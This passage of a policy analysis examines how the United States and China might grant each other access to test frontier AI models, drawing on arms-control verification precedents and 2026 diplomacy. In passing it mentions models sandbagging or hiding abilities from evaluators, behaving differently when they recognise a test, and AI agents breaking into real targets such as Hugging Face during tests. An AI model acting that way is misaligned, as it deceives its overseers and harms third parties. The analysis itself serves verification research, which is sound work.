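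Official access is more sensitive when it comes without safeguards, includes the raw reasoning, or covers a model that the public can't use. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could limit distillation by keeping their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Evaluating such a model might be a rival's only way to obtain its outputs, so the host would have good reason to insist on its strictest rules.

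The defences against commercial distillation could also ruin an evaluation that the host has not approved. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills, a pattern that benchmarks also produce. The agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that they also advise limiting the depth of the model's reasoning and switching suspected users to weaker models without telling them.

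A foreign institute that tests an American model through the public service could therefore measure a deliberately weakened model without ever knowing it. An evaluator can much more safely assume that the model is genuine if the host has registered the evaluator's accounts and promised in writing to exempt them from these measures. For open-weight models such as Kimi K3, the host has nothing left to protect in the weights or outputs, and the evaluator can test its own copy.

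## What rival states conceded in weapons inspections

Arms control offers the best record of rivals showing each other things they wanted to keep secret. The United States had proposed on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the two countries made them central to a treaty, according to an official American history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993).

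### Missiles in sealed canisters

That treaty was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, but each side was allowed the same 185 short-notice inspections, with 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for five more. Once an inspection team named a site, the host country had nine hours to take the team there. Ten inspectors then had 24 hours to examine the site with tape measures, scales and Polaroid cameras. If something puzzled them, their escorts photographed it and each side kept a copy of the photograph.

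The hardest problem was telling a missile the treaty allowed from one it banned. The Soviet Union was still making the long-range SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk, and the missile's first stage and canister closely resembled those of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched its gates around the clock, but they could not go in. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they could X-ray railcars to measure the missile's second stage, which was 3.07 metres long in an SS-25 and 2.87 metres in an SS-20. They could also have eight randomly chosen canisters opened each year.

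At missile bases, the inspectors measured neutrons, which pass through a closed canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their neutron readings differed. In 1989, an American team measured both types to set a benchmark. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

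Opening canisters at random made cheating risky without exposing every missile. If a plant shipped 100 canisters a year and ten held banned missiles, opening eight at random would give inspectors a 58% chance of finding at least one banned missile.

The inspectors could conclude that the canisters they checked held no SS-20s. They learned almost nothing about the warheads' design, and they could not search undeclared sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty also relied on satellites and other remote sensing.

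Moscow accepted inspections because it wanted the treaty. The National Security Archive (2019), which published documents from the negotiations, reports that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal and then offering to go further. American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes, so the Soviet military supported the treaty even though the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Mikhail Gorbachev also hoped for a larger agreement on strategic weapons. The United States let Soviet monitors into a former rocket motor plant in Utah to reciprocate.

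Moscow also had little to gain by cheating. A 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, pointed out that the permitted SS-25 could hit any target the banned SS-20 could. The INF inspections are therefore weaker evidence of what a state would concede over a technology it considers decisive and cannot replace.

Even agreed access led to disputes. In March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray three railcars, citing concerns about storing the images and operating the machine safely. The Soviets did open one canister for inspection. After the US Secretary of State protested, experts from both governments spent five days at the plant, and the X-rays began by the end of the month. Over 13 years, a joint commission met 26 times and the two sides made 16 amendments to the inspection procedures, according to the U.S. Department of State.

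New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range weapons. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors confirmed, among other things, how many warheads a missile carried (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

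Those counts went out of date once the inspections stopped in March 2020. Schneider (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that Russia could since have loaded many more warheads onto its missiles. This is unproven, but the old reports cannot rule it out. The INF inspections, which ended in 2001, did not permanently protect that treaty either. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

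### Measuring a nuclear test on the rival's ground

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 measured performance, which makes it the closest of these cases to a capability evaluation. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, but their estimates came from distant seismographs, and the strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock as well as the explosive yield. Each country therefore let the other measure one explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in September.

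The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up. An instrument on the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable thousands of times a second and timed the echoes to calculate how much cable was left. The speed of the shock wave showed how powerful the explosion was.

Signals from the first instants of an explosion can also reveal how a bomb works. The verification rules the two countries signed in 1990 let the host use devices that kept those signals out of the visitors' records. Washington had reason to agree because it wanted Moscow to accept its cable method, and Moscow had reason to agree because it wanted to answer the accusation that it had broken the limit.

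The host chose the bomb, and both sides had agreed in advance that its yield would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The measurement was good evidence about that explosion, but it could not rule out that the host had a larger bomb. An AI evaluator who tests only the model and setup the host chooses has the same problem.

The experiment also gave scientists an explosion of known size, which they could use to correct their seismic estimates of other tests. Similarly, one thorough evaluation of a rival's model, including fine-tuning, could show how far black-box tests had understated its abilities. An evaluator could then allow for a similar gap in the developer's other models. This correction would be much less reliable than the seismic one, which depends on the unchanging rock under a test site, because the gap varies from model to model.

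### A machine that says only yes or no

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons, some of it still in secret shapes. The two states could not lawfully show those shapes to the IAEA's inspectors, who come from many countries, because that could help others learn to build a bomb.

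Their solution was an information barrier. A detector read the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a sealed container, and a computer compared them with limits set in advance. The tests checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The inspector saw only a light for each test, because the raw readings could have revealed the exact mass and other design details.

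A row of green lights would have shown that the container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead, because any suitable lump could pass. The inspectors also had to know that the host had not rigged the lights, and the host had to know that the machine did not leak secrets. Secure enclaves, the computing counterpart, raise the same two problems.

Both governments gained a way to show progress on disarmament without revealing their weapon designs. The work ended in 2002 with prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither country put weapons material under the system. Rivals can therefore design such a system together, but the initiative doesn't show that they would rely on it.

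### Covering what inspectors need not see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes furthest on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can't refuse the inspection, but the convention's executive council can stop it by a three-quarters vote.

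The host can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. The inspectors report both their findings and how much access they received, so there is a record if the host hides a great deal.

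No member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Wasil and colleagues, who suggest similar inspections for data centres, describe challenge inspections as "conducted" by the convention's inspectorate. A state that requests one risks a diplomatic dispute and a request in return, and a search that found nothing could help a cheater. Members may have accepted the rule partly because they expected few requests, so it is weak evidence of what a rival would allow if inspectors arrived.

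Harack and colleagues write that states took decades to solve the verification problem before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to examine the civilian biotechnology industry and might learn its trade secrets. AI resembles biotechnology in this respect, since the same companies and models serve civilian customers and governments.

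The table compares the five arrangements with levels of access to a model. The matches are approximate.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could establish | What stayed hidden | Closest level of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | no banned missile in the canisters checked | warhead design, inside of the plant | black-box, with a few random checks inside |
| New START | number of warheads on a chosen missile | warhead design | grey-box, showing one internal number |
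| Joint Verification Experiment | yield of one explosion | bomb design | black-box, with the evaluator's own instrument |
| Trilateral Initiative | whether plutonium met agreed limits | exact mass and shape | remote white-box, returning only yes or no |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | whether there were signs of banned chemicals in the places seen | unrelated papers, equipment and processes | grey-box, with the host covering parts |

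None of the arrangements let inspectors take the weapon home, which would be the equivalent of handing over the weights.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector who saw inside a warhead might learn something valuable but would still need plutonium, factories and years of work to build one, whereas an evaluator who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. A host therefore has a stronger reason to refuse white-box access than any state had to refuse to open a warhead canister.

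Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can check a program line by line to make sure it releases only the agreed result. A host could therefore give software deeper access than it would give a person, provided the chip running the program is secure.

The more serious difficulty is that a host may want its AI model to look weak, and a weak result is much easier to fake than a strong one. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host wanted the inspection equipment to show green lights, and it could get them only by presenting real plutonium or defeating the equipment.

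The INF inspectors did prove an absence, but they had a short list of things to check, such as whether a missile's second stage was 3.07 metres long. Better software could not change that length. A model's abilities are open-ended, and a new harness can reveal more of them, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator would have to decide which abilities to test, and repeat the tests as tools improved.

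The INF method of checking everything from outside and opening a few items at random could still help. A host could allow black-box tests in 20 fields, then let the evaluator pick five at random for fine-tuning. The evaluator would have to keep the choice secret until the host had locked the weights. If the host had hidden an ability in one field, the evaluator would have a 25% chance of picking it. That might deter a host that expected many inspections, but a single inspection would provide only weak evidence.

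Harack and colleagues offer a pessimistic reading of the history, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. They also offer a more balanced reading, in which new technologies have sometimes made governments seriously consider controls that were unthinkable before. The INF case is consistent with the pessimistic reading, because both sides kept long-range missiles that could do the same job.

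### An IAEA for AI

Proposals for AI verification borrow mostly from arms control's methods for counting things. Wasil and colleagues call New START a suggestive precedent for data centre inspections, in which inspectors could check chips against a declared inventory. They also point to the numbered, tamper-evident seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material. Under their proposal, inspectors could visit AI developers to review their code and evaluation methods and interview staff. But the paper is about detecting banned training runs and data centres, and it leaves to future work how to check whether states carry out required model evaluations.

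*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of 24 IAEA tools. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI looks easy to build because no government has to consent. Voluntary reports by developers look moderately feasible. Mandatory lists of the hardware in each data centre look unlikely for now because they need an international body with the power to demand them.

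Krawec reports that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable because of differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Krawec replies, fairly, that these objections concern the agency as a whole and that some of its tools could still transfer. The three tools Krawec discusses in detail could help an evaluating state learn which models exist and how much computing power a rival has, but none of them measures what a model can do.

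The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and its inspectors can weigh material and compare the result with the state's records. Evaluators have no comparable threshold for when a model becomes dangerous, and a developer can copy a model without using up any material.

The IAEA's routine inspections are also a poor guide to what the leading AI states would accept from each other. The agency's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers let it inspect only civilian facilities that they volunteer, and the leading AI states are in a position more like theirs.

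## What the United States and China now offer each other

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In Lima later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed the channel.

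### The record to early December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks about AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant, predicted the first meeting would settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Even that would help, because any agreement on access has to specify which models it covers.

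Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Shortly before he met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, he said he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

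Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. They agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from the two governments. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House did not define an incident, so it is unclear whether Washington would have to report it if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

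Bessent came closest to the subject of evaluation in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could show each state how the other looks for dangerous abilities, but it would not show what any particular model can do.

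Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. These accounts do not report whether the exchange on testing took place.

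The public accounts of the talks up to early December mention no offer by either government to let the other test its models. Either may have made one in private, but both have been quick to announce much smaller steps. Trump and Xi could next discuss it at the G20 summit near Miami, which is on 14–15 December according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Trade may take up much of that meeting, which is expected to decide on tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' tariff truce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

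### An unequal starting point

American testers can examine many of China's best models without an agreement, because they can download the weights and fine-tune them. Chinese testers can do the same with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the leading American models are closed.

Even black-box access is awkward for the Chinese side. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), American companies officially bar users in China, so Chinese researchers reach the models through overseas proxies, which their government has implicitly tolerated. A tester who uses a proxy may trigger the companies' defences against distillation and get answers from a weakened model, so a failed test would be even weaker evidence than usual that the model lacks an ability.

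The size of the American lead depends on the measure. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 15% behind on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap in a single field can be much larger than the average, as Kimi K3's score of zero on ExploitBench suggests.

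Both governments moved to restrict access in 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

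The US government was concerned that there might be a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI safety body before release. Washington seems to have eased the ban on Mythos by early July, judging by an earlier report linked in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

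The order's literal wording also covered testers from allied governments, such as AISI's. A Chinese evaluator would therefore need a written exemption before starting work. Without one, a similar order could end a test abruptly, leaving the evaluator with too few attempts to conclude much from the failures.

The evidence that China wants to keep the weights of its strongest models private is weaker. MacCarthy wrote in July that Beijing was moving towards requiring this and limiting the models to approved users, because it feared American attacks on Chinese networks. He did not cite an order or a published rule. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with public weights the same month, so any such policy either had not taken effect or did not cover that model. MacCarthy also reports that the authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor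 those users.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, including those in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rule targets companies that rent computing power, but an evaluator with remote white-box access also runs their own program on someone else's chips. A Chinese evaluator seeking such access to an American model might therefore also need an exemption from the rule.

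### Equal access or equal information

The two governments could call an exchange fair if both granted the same access, or if both learned the same amount. The INF Treaty used equal access, giving each side the same number of short-notice inspections although the Soviet Union had far more sites to inspect. For AI, equal access and equal learning would give very different results.

Suppose each state has a strong closed model, and one state (the leader) is ahead of the other (the follower) in the field under test. The table shows what each would gain if both granted the same access.

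| Both states grant | Leader learns | Follower learns | Leader's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods only | how the follower looks for dangerous abilities | how the leader looks for them | the follower's developers learn which tests to expect |
| Black-box access | some things the follower's model can do | some things the leader's model can do | transcripts of its model succeeding |
| Black-box access and fine-tuning | whether the follower's model has abilities that queries missed | how much better the leader's model gets with training | a way around its safeguards |
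| Remote white-box access | whether the follower's model shows internal signs of concealment | whether the leader's model shows them | details of the model's design, and the weights if security fails |
| Copies of the weights | how a weaker model works | how the leader's model works | the whole model |

Black-box access would probably answer the follower's main question better than the leader's. The follower wants to know how far ahead the leader is, and a single working exploit proves that the leader's model can do at least that much. The leader wants to know whether the follower has caught up. If the follower's model fails a task, the leader will find it hard to rule out refusal, poor elicitation and sandbagging with queries alone.

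The leader also gives away more useful data. If the two states let each other run ExploitBench ten times on their models, a leader whose model solved 20 of the 41 flaws each time would hand over about 200 transcripts of successful attacks, while a follower whose model solved none would hand over only failures. The leader could reduce this loss by limiting how many successful transcripts the evaluators keep.

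Fine-tuning would help the leader most, because it addresses several explanations for a failed test. However, the leader would have to send the follower its training examples and offer the same service on its own model. Adding log-probabilities for the evaluator's own text would require little from either side.

Remote white-box access would make both sides depend on the security of the chips. Chinese evaluators would probably have to trust an American chip, and American evaluators in China might have to trust a Chinese one. If the security failed in either country, the country leading in AI would lose the more valuable model.

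Equal access to weights would be the most lopsided exchange, because the follower would receive the best model in the world and the leader would receive one it might have little use for. If the follower had already published its weights, the leader would gain nothing.

For the United States and China to have equal information, each must be able to answer the same question about the other's models with similar confidence, such as whether a model can write a browser exploit. American testers can already fine-tune Kimi K3 to find out. For Chinese testers to be as confident about a closed American model, the United States would have to let them fine-tune it on American servers, while China would not have to grant anything new.

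An American official could fairly object that Chinese companies chose to publish their weights and that the United States owes nothing in return. A Chinese official could fairly reply that exchanging black-box access would leave the United States knowing much more about Chinese models than China knows about American ones. Neither argument settles the matter, but the United States has the stronger bargaining position because it already has most of the access it would ask for. China would have to offer something else, such as access to unreleased models or a trade concession.

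If China did close its strongest models, American testers could no longer test new ones without permission. The United States would then have a reason to bargain, and giving both countries equal access would come closer to giving them equal information. An agreement on access might therefore become more likely.

### What officials, companies and researchers want

American officials want to talk without giving up their lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend the country against "dangerous" Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*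 (2026). After Shenzhen, he said both presidents wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Kratsios's objection probably rules out an international inspectorate but leaves room for a bilateral arrangement between technical agencies.

Xi told Trump in September that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also called for AI to remain under human control and for joint efforts to prevent its misuse. Curi and Caputo report that the ministry had earlier pushed back against American companies' calls to slow AI development and warned against "fear-mongering". None of this commits China to letting foreigners test its models. China would have the most to gain from a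 general principle of openness, since the American models are the closed ones. Brookings lists Chinese access to them among the issues the talks need to settle.

Each state also suspects that the other wants intelligence more than safety. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, said that dialogue helps Washington see where China is going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, according to Chow. A Chinese official who read this would have reason to be wary of American evaluators.

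The heads of AI companies have called for the United States and China to coordinate safety standards, Curi and Caputo report, though the Trump administration has rejected industry's calls to slow down. Amodei and Altman have promised deep access to outside evaluators, but those they have named are private organisations, not rival governments. Anthropic's accusations about distillation suggest it would resist giving a Chinese team many transcripts. The company also objected that applying the standard behind the June order to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that humanity might not keep control of AI far more capable than people, according to VOA. Both countries share that worry, which makes loss of control an easier subject for joint testing than hacking skill.

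Policy researchers mostly recommend starting small. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents. A scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

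James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the same Brookings event as Sheehan and Chan that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. MacCarthy is more ambitious and wants a neutral technical body to set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would then test every model, including open Chinese ones, against those standards before release.

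Verification researchers are working on a later stage, which is how to check compliance with rules. Harack and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart favour a jointly verified data centre, and Wasil and colleagues propose inspections. The two governments have not yet written a rule limiting what a model may be able to do, and Lewis is probably right that they aren't ready to negotiate one. But Harack and colleagues expect the engineering to take years, so waiting for a treaty before starting it would leave the negotiators without a verification system to rely on.

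### The level that looks attainable

Neither government has said what access it would accept, so the rest of this section is inferred from what they have done and what they would have to give up at each level of access.

As the easiest next step, the United States and China could each run the same tests, with the same token budget, on their own copies of Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b, then compare scores. Neither side would gain any new access. If American testers got 50% on a task and Chinese testers got 30% with identical weights, the difference would come from the testers' methods or from chance. Each government would learn how much its own tests might understate a model's abilities, much as the Joint Verification Experiment helped scientists correct their seismic estimates. Either side could hold back its best methods, but it would then learn less about how good they were. The comparison fits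 Bessent's promised exchange of testing practices and would give the experts a concrete result to discuss.

Black-box access to models already on sale looks like the deepest access the two states might grant each other soon. The host would exempt the evaluator's accounts from its defences against distillation. This testing would reveal little more than customers can already extract, and it wouldn't depend on secure chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models in a similar way. The host would be less likely to switch off its safeguards for a rival, particularly after agents in AISI's tests attacked real targets.

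Black-box access would let an evaluator prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Some American officials may think this benefit too modest to justify exempting Chinese testers from the rules. If so, exchanges between the two countries could remain limited to methods for some time.

A fine-tuning service would produce better evidence about a model's limits, but it is less likely because the host would have to let a rival train its best closed model to be more dangerous. Remote white-box access would probably have to wait until there was hardware or a jointly guarded building that both states trusted. Neither state has a plausible reason to hand over the weights of its closed models.

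A written limit on capabilities would do most to change this. If the two states agreed not to deploy models that could carry out certain attacks unaided, each would need evidence that the other's models could not do so. Black-box tests would not provide that evidence, so the negotiators would have to discuss fine-tuning. The agreement on military AI does not create this need, because it concerns how armed forces use a model rather than what the model can do.

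A serious incident could also lead to more access. Suppose Washington used the new channel to report that a Chinese company's closed model had attacked an American hospital, and Beijing denied the model could have done it. The Americans could ask to send the recorded prompts to the model again. If the model repeated the attack, the test would show that it was capable of it. If it did not, Beijing's denial would remain unproven, because the company could have changed the model since the incident.

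Domestic politics could just as easily take access away. Trump and Xi have relied heavily on their personal relationship to keep relations steady. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling that they would push hard for tighter chip controls once the new US Congress takes office in January 2027. The trade truce also comes up for renewal on 10 January. The dialogue depends on the two presidents and, like the Geneva talks, could end before either state has tested anything.
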